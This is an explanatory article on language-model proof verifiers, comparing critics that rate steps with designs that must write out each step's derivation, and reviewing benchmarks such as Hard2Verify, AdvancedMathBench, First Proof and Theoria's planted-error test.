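# Proof verifiers that must expand each step before accepting it

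## What is an unjustified step, and why do language-model critics accept it?

A proof verifier is a program that reads a mathematical proof and decides whether to accept it. For proofs in a formal language, such as that of the proof assistant Lean, the decision is mechanical. But most proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and the verifier for these is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, told to look for mistakes. Developers use such verifiers to pick the best of many machine-written proofs, to reward a model during training, and to reduce how much human referees have to read.

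The common design is a rating verifier, which judges a step or a whole proof as written and need not derive anything itself. Some newer designs require the verifier to write an expansion before accepting a step. An expansion is a more detailed derivation that reaches the same assertion by the author's route. If the verifier cannot write one, it does not accept the step. Whether this requirement is worth the extra work depends on how ordinary critics fail, and their most troublesome failures are on steps that are true but unproved.

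### Errors and gaps

Each assertion in a proof should follow from the problem's assumptions, earlier assertions, or results the reader may take as known, and the surrounding text should show how.

A critical error is a false statement or an invalid inference that breaks the chain. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, give a neat one: from A > B and C > D, conclude that A − C > B − D. (Try 5 > 4 and 3 > 0. The rule would make 2 greater than 4.)

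A justification gap is a step whose stated argument does not establish its conclusion, though the conclusion may well be true. Suppose a proof asserts that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², because 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². The assertion is true, but three cases don't prove it. The same reasoning would "prove" that n² + n + 41 is always prime, which holds for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40. People call this hand-waving. Often the step relies on a hidden premise, a claim that the author neither stated earlier nor supplied in the justification.

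Huang and Yang's grading prompt, which they wrote for solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), treats critical errors and gaps differently. When the grader finds a critical error, it stops checking everything that depends on the error and checks only the independent parts of the proof. When it finds a gap, it explains what is missing, assumes that the conclusion is true, and reads on. The prompt forbids the grader to fill the gap itself. Huang and Yang reject a solution if it has a major gap that nobody can repair, but they accept that a minor gap may just be a concise argument. They report from long use, without measurements, that their verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged "gaps" that no mathematician would call gaps.

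Other graders use different standards. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, and a step that needs only a little extra justification counts as recoverable. The completeness prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) excuses a skipped step that follows without much work, but if the author dismissed the step as trivial, the grader should assume that the author cannot derive it. This rule is less harsh than it sounds, because the author was a language model explicitly told not to do this. Whether a step has a gap therefore depends on the standard applied, and a line that suffices in a research paper may earn no credit in an exam.

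### Why a fluent critic lets a gap through

The clearest example comes from logic puzzles, where the standard for a justified step is not in dispute. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 900 problems, each with a list of rules and facts in everyday language and a conclusion that follows from them. They had language models write derivations, then marked these by translating every step into symbolic logic and passing it to Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. They also tried language models as judges.

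Under Rule 5 of one puzzle, anything that is "Operational" and has "Dispensers" is "Controlled". The model QwQ-32B had established Operational, cited the fact Dispensers, and concluded Controlled without citing the rule. Prover9 rejected the step because two properties do not entail a third without a premise connecting them, but the model judges marked it valid.

The rule is in the puzzle and the conclusion is correct, so a reader who has the whole puzzle in mind connects the two without noticing that the author didn't. The judge checked whether the conclusion was true, when its job was to check whether the author had shown it. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias. They infer it from the judge's verdicts, and this is a single case, but the judges were unreliable more generally. Even with reference solutions, they agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps, compared with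 98.8% for the best version of the Prover9 pipeline. Some mistakes were too strict rather than too lenient. In another case, a judge rejected a valid step because it packed a three-premise inference into one line.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this tendency on a larger scale by deleting a required computation from worked solutions to school word problems. Madiraju then asked four models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, whether the answer followed. They passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a missing step. The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions into which Madiraju had inserted an invented fact, so it was not simply approving everything, but it flagged only 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2% of intact ones. The proposed explanation is that an invented fact is visible on the page, whereas a reader can notice a missing step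 only by reconstructing the derivation.

That is close to an argument for making verifiers write expansions, but the experiment has weaknesses. The models were asked whether the answer followed, and it often does when the missing step is easy to infer. Madiraju grants that passing such a solution is defensible. The models were also small, and one of them answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items. The experiment shows that the models were insensitive to omitted steps, which is a weaker finding than that they accept bad reasoning.

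### How often critics fail on real proofs

A verifier can make two mistakes. False acceptance is passing a step or proof that is flawed or unjustified, and false rejection is refusing one that is sound by the standard of its field. The literature uses "false positive" for both. Kong and colleagues use it for a flawed proof that was accepted. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) treats "contains an error" as the positive class, so its false positives are false rejections.

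Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share *a* of sound items a verifier accepts and the share *r* of flawed items it rejects, or 2*ar*/(*a* + *r*). A verifier that accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so it scores zero. Its balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates, would be 50% even though it rejects no flawed items.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is still the most careful step-by-step test of ordinary critics, and it uses both measures. It takes 80 recent problems, most of them open-ended, from ten olympiad-level competitions, and includes 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were then frontier models. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, 1,080 as correct and 780 as incorrect. They marked a step incorrect if it rested on an insufficiently justified claim or built on an earlier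 mistake.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, and the weak ones all erred by marking nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and a balanced F1 of 24.7, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of the good steps and caught about 14% of the bad ones. GPT-5 led with a balanced F1 of 85.8. The researchers also read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, and repeatedly found under-justified claims that it had accepted. One solution contained a general identity proved only at a single point, and another left out a case in a proof by cases.

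The strict labels make the raw catch rate somewhat hard to interpret. A verifier that follows Huang and Yang's procedure, assuming a gap's conclusion and reading on, would pass later steps that Hard2Verify counts as wrong because they depend on an earlier error. But this can't account for a catch rate of 14%. Gap-filling can't fully explain it either, because the stronger solvers, which are best able to supply a missing premise, were generally also the stronger critics. Some weak critics probably pass a step without filling the gap, because they can't follow it and it looks like mathematics.

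Newer models do better on this benchmark. Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini as a plain judge eight times per proof, counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it, and caught around 90% of the bad steps. The same method missed about 40% of the known errors in research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake.

Larger models also misjudge harder proofs. The verification half of AdvancedMathBench has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, with expert verdicts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, and it rejected 55.1% for a reason that agreed with the experts'. Of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted in the error analysis, 74 contained what the benchmark calls reasoning errors, a class that includes both unjustified leaps and false statements, and 25 were structurally incomplete. It also rejected 95 valid proofs,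 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission as a real defect. Error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower, because the benchmark's makers deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier had wavered.

### Seeing better, or only rejecting more

A critic that catches more flaws may have become more perceptive, or merely more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart sound and flawed work look to the verifier. The threshold, *c*, is how bad things must look before it rejects. Let H be the share of flawed proofs that it rejects and F the share of sound proofs that it rejects. With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the usual estimates, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

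d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher *c* means more reluctance to reject. Here are three models from AdvancedMathBench, with d′ and *c* worked out from the published rates:

| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
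| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

By balanced F1, GPT-5.5 is far ahead. By d′ the three are about level, and GPT-5.5 is just quicker to reject. In fact ten of the eleven configurations on the benchmark have a d′ between roughly 1.2 and 1.5, so most of the spread in the headline score looks like a spread in strictness. (The formula assumes that the evidence for sound and for flawed proofs varies equally, which nobody has checked here, so small differences in d′ mean nothing.)

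It is easy to make a language model more suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models audit restaurant recommendations and varied only how elaborately the recommender described its own checking. The models caught nearly every planted error throughout, but as the description grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

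Changing the prompt can have a similar effect on a proof grader. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave one model a general grading prompt and then Huang and Yang's strict one. On 204 competition proofs, the share of sound proofs accepted fell from 99.9% to 87%, while false acceptances fell about sevenfold, judging by the published precision figures. That seems a good tradeoff, but the strict prompt did worse on a second set, which had equal numbers of right and wrong final answers. There, acceptance of solutions with the right answer fell from 75% to 16%, while precision rose only from 58% to 65%. Some of those rejections may have been deserved, since a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, but d′ did not improve.

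One way round the problem is to fix the rate of false rejection and compare how many invalid solutions are caught. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using repeated votes from the open model gpt-oss-120b. With at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, voting removed 69% of the invalid ones on Hard2Verify but only 36% on a set of research-level problems. Extra votes soon stopped helping. As Nie and colleagues point out, moving the threshold only trades false rejections against false acceptances.

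### Two burdens of proof

A rating verifier treats a step as sound unless it finds a flaw, so it accepts both sound steps and steps whose flaws it missed. Even with a prompt that requires rigorous justification everywhere, such as Huang and Yang's, the critic must still notice when the justification is missing.

A verifier can instead presume nothing about a step and accept it only once it has been justified. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026), every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" only once the model has written a complete derivation, with support for each outside result it uses. It becomes "flawed" only if the model can produce a flaw witness, which is an exact false statement or invalid inference. Failing to derive a hard step is not evidence that the step is wrong, so the step stays open, and a proof with an open step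 doesn't pass. *Theoria* (2026) similarly requires the proof author's stated reason to justify the entire change from one state of the argument to the next.

A verifier's ignorance or haste causes false acceptances under the first rule and false rejections under the second. By itself, switching to the second rule only raises the threshold for acceptance. If these designs also distinguish justified steps from unjustified ones better, the improvement has to come from writing out the expansion. A verifier that supplies a missing premise must now write it down, and can then compare it with what the author wrote.

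## How does a verifier expand a step before accepting it?

In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport needed a proof for an introductory class of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which says that two sets have the same size if each fits one-to-one inside the other. He took a half-page proof from John Kelley's well-known topology textbook and began adding explanations for his students. Five pages in, he realised that the proof was wrong. Some twenty years later, he wanted a convincing but incorrect proof for a lecture, so he went back to Kelley's and reread it repeatedly without finding the error. He then started rewriting it in numbered steps and found the error within minutes.

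Lamport (1993) tells this story in *How to Write a Proof* to recommend the numbered format, in which every step has its own proof, which can itself be a list of smaller steps. When he and Martín Abadi rewrote some of their own conventional proofs this way, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. His rule of thumb is to expand a proof until the lowest-level statements are obvious, and then expand it one more level.

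Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, decides what needs expanding by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" at every assertion. His example is a textbook proof that a function with a positive derivative on an interval is increasing there. The proof begins by letting a and b be two points in the interval with a < b, and the child asks why there are two such points. They may not exist, since the textbook counts a single point, and even the empty set, as an interval. The child therefore rejects the first line, though no mathematician would reject the proof, because a mathematician sees at once that it only has to deal with such pairs if they exist. Lamport rewords the line to say this.

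N. G. de Bruijn wanted proofs that a machine could process and a mathematician could still recognise, so he set out a language for them in *The mathematical vernacular, a language for mathematics with typed sets* (1987). Wiedijk explains in *The Mathematical Vernacular* that the name is slightly misleading, because de Bruijn meant a formal language close in style to mathematicians' prose, not the prose itself. Sun, whose verifier is the main subject here, borrows the idea that a proof has natural stopping points but drops the formal grammar.

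*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) describes an early way to do this with language models. For each step, a model states the step's purpose and picks out the earlier statements it depends on. A fresh call then carries out the step from those statements alone, without access to the original, and a last call compares the two results. In the paper's example, a solution completes the square in 6x = x² + y² and gets a circle of radius 3/2. The regenerated step gives radius 3, so SelfCheck flags the original.

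On 100 multiple-choice questions, SelfCheck with GPT-3.5 had a balanced accuracy of 66.7%. The same model scored 57.2% when it just judged each step, and 63% to 64% when it first picked out the relevant context and then looked for errors. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from narrowing the context, and only 2.5 to 3.6 points from redoing the step.

SelfCheck also compares only conclusions, a weakness that matters more for proofs than for answers. If the original solution had reached the right circle through bad reasoning, or with no reasoning at all, the regenerated step would still have supported it.

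### Writing out the step

Sun's verifier is GPT-5.4 running as an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. It can search the web and keep notes in text files, but it has no proof assistant or list of approved theorems.

The agent first splits the proof into steps that each make at most one new assertion. Every sentence with mathematical content has to appear word for word in at least one step's file, which makes it harder for the agent to lose an awkward sentence or quietly improve it. Then it takes the most critical unresolved step, expands it, and sorts whatever the expansion uses into three sets:

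- Γ, the local context, holds hypotheses, definitions and earlier results from the proof itself. Some may be implicit, but all must be in force at that point. An assumption made for one case of a case analysis lapses when the case ends.
- Σ, the outside knowledge, holds non-trivial facts from the literature or from what specialists in the field take as known.
- T, the routine background, holds rules of logic, simple algebra and trivial facts.

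Writing a for the step's assertion, the step is valid if there are sets such that

Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a,

which means that a follows from the local context and the outside knowledge, with the routine background supplying the small moves. The contents of all three sets must also be sound, and the derivation must use the method that the author's text calls for.

Most of what the agent must write down concerns the outside facts in Σ. For each one, it records the exact statement it uses, a proof or a precise source, and why the fact applies here. The agent is not allowed to confirm a fact just because the fact looks standard. If any outside fact lacks support, the agent records the derivation as only conditionally closed and doesn't accept the step.

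No separate program enforces any of this. The agent fills in the form and decides whether it has done so properly. Sun acknowledges this, but assumes that trying to write out the details is enough to expose hidden errors.

### An easy step and a false one

Sun's simplest example is the usual proof that √2 is irrational. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then 2b² = a², so a² is even. The next step concludes that a is even.

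Here Γ contains "a² is even" and "a is an integer". The step doesn't state the second fact, which comes from how the proof chose a and b, but the conclusion needs it because √2 also has an even square and isn't an even integer. Σ contains only the general fact that, for every integer n, if n² is even then n is even. T needs only the basic rule for applying an "if … then" statement. Before accepting the step, the agent must support the fact in Σ. It can do this by noting that every odd number has the form 2m + 1, so its square, 4m² + 4m + 1, is odd.

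Two steps later the proof substitutes a = 2k and gets 2b² = 4k². Here Σ is empty, and the step follows from facts in T such as (2k)² = 2k · 2k. Sun doesn't ask the agent to reduce such facts to axioms, because that would make the text enormous and the model worse at the job. The border between Σ and T is adjustable, and in a paper for number theorists T could reasonably include the fact about even squares.

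The harder example is a flawed proof by Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. The proof concerns which groups can be the fundamental group of a certain kind of compact manifold. It involves an infinite space X with a symmetry γ that moves every point and, applied twice, returns every point to where it started. Gluing each point x of X to γ(x) gives a smaller space Y, which X covers twice.

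The argument uses the Euler characteristic. For a shape made of finitely many cells (points, edges, faces and so on), this is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. A variant, the compactly supported Euler characteristic χ_c, also makes sense for many infinite spaces. Aletheia calculates a number L, which describes how γ acts on X, in two ways. One calculation correctly gives L = ±1. The other starts from a correct formula,

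χ_c(Y) = ½ (χ_c(X) + L),

and adds the claim that χ_c(X) = 2χ_c(Y). Together these force L = 0. Since 0 isn't ±1, Aletheia concludes that no such manifold exists.

Aletheia bases the claim on the general rule that χ_c of the upper space is k times χ_c of the lower one in any k-sheeted covering between spaces that meet some technical conditions. For finite shapes, the same rule holds for the ordinary Euler characteristic because each cell below has exactly k cells above it. This counting argument doesn't work for X, which has infinitely many cells, and the general rule is false.

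When a model expands the step, Γ contains the facts that X is a double cover of Y, that both are manifolds, and that the relevant cohomology is finite-dimensional. Σ contains the rule and three facts that ensure X and Y meet its conditions. The claim follows by setting k = 2. The derivation is correct, but the step is still invalid because one of the statements in Σ is false. A careless verifier could write all this out and still accept the step. The expansion helps by putting the rule on its own line, where the agent has to find a proof or a source for it.

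### When the agent can neither prove nor refute a step

Sun thinks GPT-5.4 would struggle to disprove this rule, since counterexamples are hard to find online and the model probably hasn't learned any. So the agent may end up with a claim it can neither support nor refute.

A step stays OPEN until the agent can either mark it VERIFIED or produce a flaw witness and mark it FLAWED. A flaw witness can be a false statement, an invalid inference, a contradiction with local context that the agent has already verified, or a misapplied outside theorem. A failed expansion is not a flaw witness and leaves the step OPEN, because otherwise any theorem too hard for the agent would be recorded as the author's error.

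The agent still rejects a proof if a step stays open, so even with this distinction, a correct proof can fail because the agent can't follow it. But the distinction keeps the agent working on the step instead of stopping at the first difficulty. It also lets the user see whether the agent found a mistake or ran out of ideas, and a human referee would want to treat those cases very differently.

When the agent marks a step FLAWED, it gets a separate prompt to investigate its own accusation. It rereads the sources and checks whether the witness refutes the author's sentence or inference as written. Loose wording doesn't count unless it changes the mathematical claim or threatens the argument. If the accusation fails, the step goes back to OPEN, not to VERIFIED, since answering one objection doesn't prove the step.

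The agent can also split a step that makes several leaps, and each part then starts as OPEN. It accepts the proof when every step is verified. If a text offers more than one proof, a single complete one is enough. The agent rejects the proof when it confirms a flaw, or when it has resumed work five times in a row without verifying or splitting anything.

Sun publishes a trace of a successful run on another Aletheia proof for the same problem, labelled 7B, which experts judged correct. One difficult step combined two separate claims from K-theory, a branch of topology. When the agent split them, it became clear that most of the remaining open steps depended on just two outside facts. The agent then marked a step as flawed because it seemed to contradict a published theorem of Rosenberg and Weinberger. On rereading the source, the agent found that the theorem concerned a different object from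 the one in the proof, and withdrew the objection. Once it had supported the two missing facts, the other steps followed quickly.

For this run, Sun gave the agent an assumption missing from the problem statement and a sketch of a reference solution. Without them, the agent never accepted the proof. The trace illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence that the agent can carry it out without help.

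### Why the verifier may not find a better proof

Sun forbids the agent to verify a step by replacing the author's inference with a different argument. A strong model with web access can often find its own reason for a true statement. That would show that the statement is true, but the author might still have given a bad reason for it, or none. In the prompts, Sun also warns the agent against using loosely related papers just to make a proof work.

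The agent may supply its own proof of a fact the author relies on, but it may not change which facts the author relies on. In the 7B run, for instance, it closed the last gap by building a four-link argument for a formula instead of citing a theorem that contained it. This may be a small new proof rather than an expansion, but it fits the rule as long as the formula serves the same purpose at the same place in the author's argument.

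The rule is much harder to apply when the author gives no reason. "Clearly, a is even" doesn't specify an argument, so almost any short derivation fits it. The local context may also include implicit facts, so Sun's verifier might accept the logic-puzzle step that Prover9 rejected in *LogicGraph*, where the missing premise was one of the puzzle's own rules. It would at least have to write that premise down first, so a reader of the notes could decide whether the author should have cited it.

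### The test on 21 research proofs

Sun tested the verifier on proofs from First Proof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians published in February 2026 after solving them privately. Of the 21 proofs, 11 were sound, nine by Aletheia and two by OpenAI. Domain experts had certified the Aletheia proofs, while the OpenAI proofs counted as correct by consensus among specialists online. The other ten proofs were flawed. Eight were model-written attempts that First Proof's experts had faulted, one was by Aletheia (7A, the one with the false covering rule), and one was by OpenAI.

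Sun ran four pipelines three times each and averaged the results. All four used GPT-5.4 at the same setting. The first asked the model for a verdict on the whole proof. The second put the model in Codex and told it to be strict and read sentence by sentence, but still to judge the whole proof. The third split the proof into sentences and had the agent analyse each in ordinary prose, without the three sets or the record of outside theorems. The fourth was the full expansion procedure. For a flawed proof, a pipeline also had to correctly identify a faulty step.

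| Pipeline | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, plain prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt in Codex | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Separate sentences | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Written expansion | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The expansion procedure rejected all ten flawed proofs, and its verdicts were the same in every trial. The other three pipelines each accepted 7A repeatedly.

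But expansion only tied with the separate-sentence pipeline on overall accuracy. It caught one more flawed proof and refused one more sound one. Both pipelines had the same three states, the same bias towards leaving steps open and the same confirmation phase, so the comparison tests the detailed bookkeeping. With a difference of one proof in each direction, it can't show that the bookkeeping helps.

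The three false rejections all involved assumptions that specialists don't bother to state. Proof 7B requires a certain group to be linear (its elements can be represented as matrices). Researchers in that area take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it, and the agent wouldn't add the assumption. Proofs 10A and 10B divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on the diagonal. Experts know that matrices in this setting normally have positive diagonals, but the agent relied only on the stated condition.

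Each proof has a hidden premise, and the agent found it. Sun calls this pedantry, and by the standard of a specialist journal these are false rejections, but a reader from outside the field might be grateful for the warning.

Ten flawed proofs are a very small sample. Even if the true rate of false acceptance were about 26%, a verifier would have a 5% chance of catching all ten. Running the same proofs three times shows that the verdicts are fairly stable, but adds no new proofs.

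Sun's follow-up suggests that the perfect score was partly luck. In ten further runs on a version of 7A cut down to its first argument, with the linearity assumption added, the agent rejected the proof nine times. In the other run, it marked the false step as verified on the first pass without examining it properly, and the procedure has no later stage that looks for flaws in verified steps. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of error per run would get three out of three runs right 73% of the time.

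The agent's reason for calling the step flawed was also poor. It objected that the covering rule contradicted other facts in the proof. The rule does contradict them, since under the proof's assumptions χ_c(X) is ±1, which can't be twice a whole number. But Aletheia's proof was by contradiction, so its assumptions were supposed to lead to one. A verifier that treats every contradiction with the local context as a flaw witness could reject a correct proof for the same reason. The scoring rule gave credit for finding the right step, whatever the agent's reason.

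Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun used a single prompt asking it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training. This is plausible because the problems, solutions and expert comments were all public, but the same suspicion applies to GPT-5.4. Sun discarded and repeated any run if First Proof appeared in its logs. That guards against answers found during the run, but not against anything the model had learned earlier. If Gemini's score isn't due to leakage, then a better model or a better-worded question can match the whole expansion procedure on this set. Sun didn't run that procedure on Gemini, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

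Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. In the most similar test, Barkallah and colleagues ran a verifier on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch. Their verifier rewrites a proof into modules and rates the argument in each one, but it doesn't have to derive the conclusion itself.

### A stricter default without the expansion

A verifier can also put the burden of proof on the author without writing any expansions. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a verifier to score model-written proofs of 398 recent theorems in theoretical computer science. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 receive only the problem and the final proof, and the proof passes if at least two accept it.

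Each run first checks the proof's structure, including whether it proves the original theorem or an easier one, whether anything is missing, and whether the cited results exist and their conditions hold. Only a proof that passes gets a line-by-line check, in which the run must treat any step it is uncertain about as not established. A companion prompt, for the verifier that criticises proofs while a model is still working on them, requires positive justification for every step the conclusion depends on. That verifier may not excuse a gap as minor or routine, or repair the argument by silently adding assumptions. The ban on silent repairs resembles Sun's rule about keeping to the author's route.

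Sun's verifier must write a derivation before it can accept a step. The scoring runs in Yang and colleagues' design only have to be confident that the step is correct, which is an easier condition to meet by mistake. They also have no chance to resolve a doubt, because an uncertain step fails the proof at once. Sun's agent leaves such a step open, looks for sources and tries again.

Most of the evidence for this stricter default concerns the proofs it accepts. One member of the team reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score the same submissions, the number of theorems with an accepted proof barely changed for some proof-writing systems (from 101 to 103 for the most successful one). It fell from 84 to 72 and from 96 to 84 for two others, so a fair number of verdicts depend on which model is judging.

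The prompts partly derive from those in *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an open-source system that plans, writes and checks proofs of research problems. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026) describes its use on a problem about fluids. The system wrote 66 candidate proofs and its verifier accepted 14, all of which an expert then confirmed. The paper calls this a zero false-positive rate. That rate doesn't count correct proofs that the verifier rejected, so some of the other 52 candidates may have been sound.

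## How can rewriting a proof expose an unstated premise?

Sun's agent writes a derivation for each step and then judges its own work. Theoria, a system Michael Saldivar and Ben Slivinski described in July 2026, gives these two jobs to different models. A "formalizer" rewrites a solution as a series of small changes to a list of facts, and a set of judges decides whether each change is justified. The judges are still rating verifiers because they don't have to derive anything, but they read the rewrite instead of the author's prose. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that this makes some flaws, especially hidden premises, much harder to miss.

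The idea of tying each step to its premises predates Theoria by a few years. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed that each step list the smallest set of earlier statements it needs, so that a model could check the step against those alone, without irrelevant text interfering. Theoria instead keeps a running list of what the argument has established and examines how the list changes.

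### The format and its rule

A state is the list of assertions in force at one point in the argument. Each transition consists of a state before, a state after, and a justification, which can be a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem. Each type of justification has its own judge. Citations include definitions, standard theorems, and rules of logic.

Saldivar and Slivinski call their central rule completeness of change: every difference between one state and the next must be accounted for. Write S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ for the states, Δᵢ for the set of differences between Sᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ, and L(jᵢ) for the changes that the justification jᵢ permits. The rule is then

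Δᵢ ⊆ L(jᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

Additions, deletions and rewordings all count as differences. If a transition adds two facts and its justification covers only one, the other is an "unlicensed mutation", and the judge should reject the transition. Theoria accepts a solution only if the initial state and every transition pass, although two later stages (a pedantry filter and a "convention lift") can overturn some rejections. It can also send the objections back to the formalizer for a limited number of repairs.

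Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, print a complete trace for Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A textbook needs a short paragraph for this, and the trace needs 16 transitions. The second one adds that 2 is prime, which textbooks often skip. It is there because the third lists the supposedly finite set of primes as p₁, …, pₙ with n ≥ 1, so there has to be at least one. (The proof would survive without it, since an empty product counts as 1 and N = 1 + 1 would still have a prime divisor. But the trace says n ≥ 1, so it has to justify n ≥ 1.)

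The second transition also shortened a label from "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H". The citation judge rejected this change, and the pedantry filter overruled the rejection. The objection was silly, but it followed the rule, because the definition of a prime doesn't justify rewording a label.

### A missing premise in number theory

Suppose a problem's premises are that p is an odd prime and a is an integer. A solution contains the line "Since p is an odd prime, a^((p−1)/2) ≡ ±1 (mod p)", meaning that the power leaves a remainder of 1 or p − 1 when divided by p. If p = 7, the exponent is 3. For a = 2, the power is 8, with remainder 1, and for a = 3, it is 27, with remainder 6. But for a = 14, the remainder is 0, so the claim also needs the premise that p does not divide a.

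The proof needs the premise that p does not divide a because it uses Fermat's little theorem, by which a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p) for every such a. Let x = a^((p−1)/2), where the exponent is an integer because p − 1 is even. Then x² ≡ 1 (mod p), so p divides (x − 1)(x + 1) and, being prime, divides one of the factors. Only the use of Fermat's theorem depends on which integer a is.

In Theoria's format, the state before the transition contains "p is an odd prime" and "a is an integer", and the state after it adds the claim about the power. The author's reason, that p is an odd prime, is already in the first state and doesn't by itself produce the claim, so the formalizer has to name something that does. The obvious choice is Euler's criterion, a theorem from 1748 that includes the claim.

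The transition now goes to the citation judge, which should compare the theorem's conditions with the first state. Euler's criterion requires an odd prime p and an integer a that p does not divide, but the state includes only the condition that p is an odd prime. The citation therefore justifies only "if p does not divide a, then a^((p−1)/2) ≡ ±1", while the solution states the congruence without requiring that p not divide a.

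To repair the gap that the citation judge detects, the formalizer has to add "p does not divide a" in an earlier transition, with its own justification. If the problem statement includes that a is coprime to p, the formalizer can mark the premise as given, and the judge for given facts checks it against the problem's wording. Otherwise, no justification exists, and the argument has to treat multiples of p as a separate case.

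### Which flaws should become easier to see

Saldivar and Slivinski divide missed errors into two kinds. In an exposure failure, the rewritten argument never presents the error in a form that a judge could check. In a judge failure, the error is there to see and the judge passes it anyway. If e is the chance that the trace exposes an error, and q is the chance that a judge catches an exposed one, the share of errors missed is

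(1 − e) + e(1 − q).

Rewriting is supposed to raise e, so it should help only with errors that prose tends to hide. The clearest case is a hidden premise, which the prose never states. An invented citation is visible in prose but easy to overlook, particularly if the claim it is attached to is true. In a trace, only the citation permits the change, so the judge has to check that the source exists and supports that change.

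Rewriting a proof doesn't make an arithmetic error easier to catch. If a solution contains 7 × 8 = 54, the judge has to do the multiplication whether or not the proof is rewritten. Rewriting doesn't help with a misapplied theorem either, because the original prose already names the theorem and shows how it was used, and the judge still has to know when the theorem applies.

Whether a mistake counts as a hidden premise or a misapplied theorem can depend on the proof's wording, though. If the author in the example had written "by Euler's criterion", the same mistake would count as a misapplied theorem, and the prediction would be that rewriting doesn't help. That is somewhat reasonable, since a reader of the prose could look up the named theorem. But the prediction is about categories of error, and whoever builds the test has some freedom in assigning errors to them.

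### The test with planted errors

Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 arguments by machine, each with one planted error, and 15 clean ones as controls. The arguments covered 15 fields, including algebra, chemistry, biology and economics, so much of the test isn't about mathematical proof. GPT-5.5 judged each argument in two ways. In the structured condition, Theoria's judges looked at individual transitions with the states before and after. In the holistic condition, GPT-5.5 assessed the whole argument in a single call.

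| Planted error | Number planted | Missed by holistic judge | Missed by Theoria's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 12 | 3 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 95 | 16 | 5 |

Theoria's judges caught 94.7% of all the errors, and the holistic judge caught 83.2%. For hidden premises, the figures were 90.6% and 62.5%. Theoria's judges caught 12 errors that the holistic judge missed, and missed one that it caught. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The published p-value of 0.0017 is from a one-sided exact McNemar test, which compares only the cases where two methods disagree. The two-sided value is 0.0034. On an earlier set of 24 hand-made errors, judged by Claude Opus, Theoria's judges caught all 24 and the holistic judge missed two, both hidden premises.

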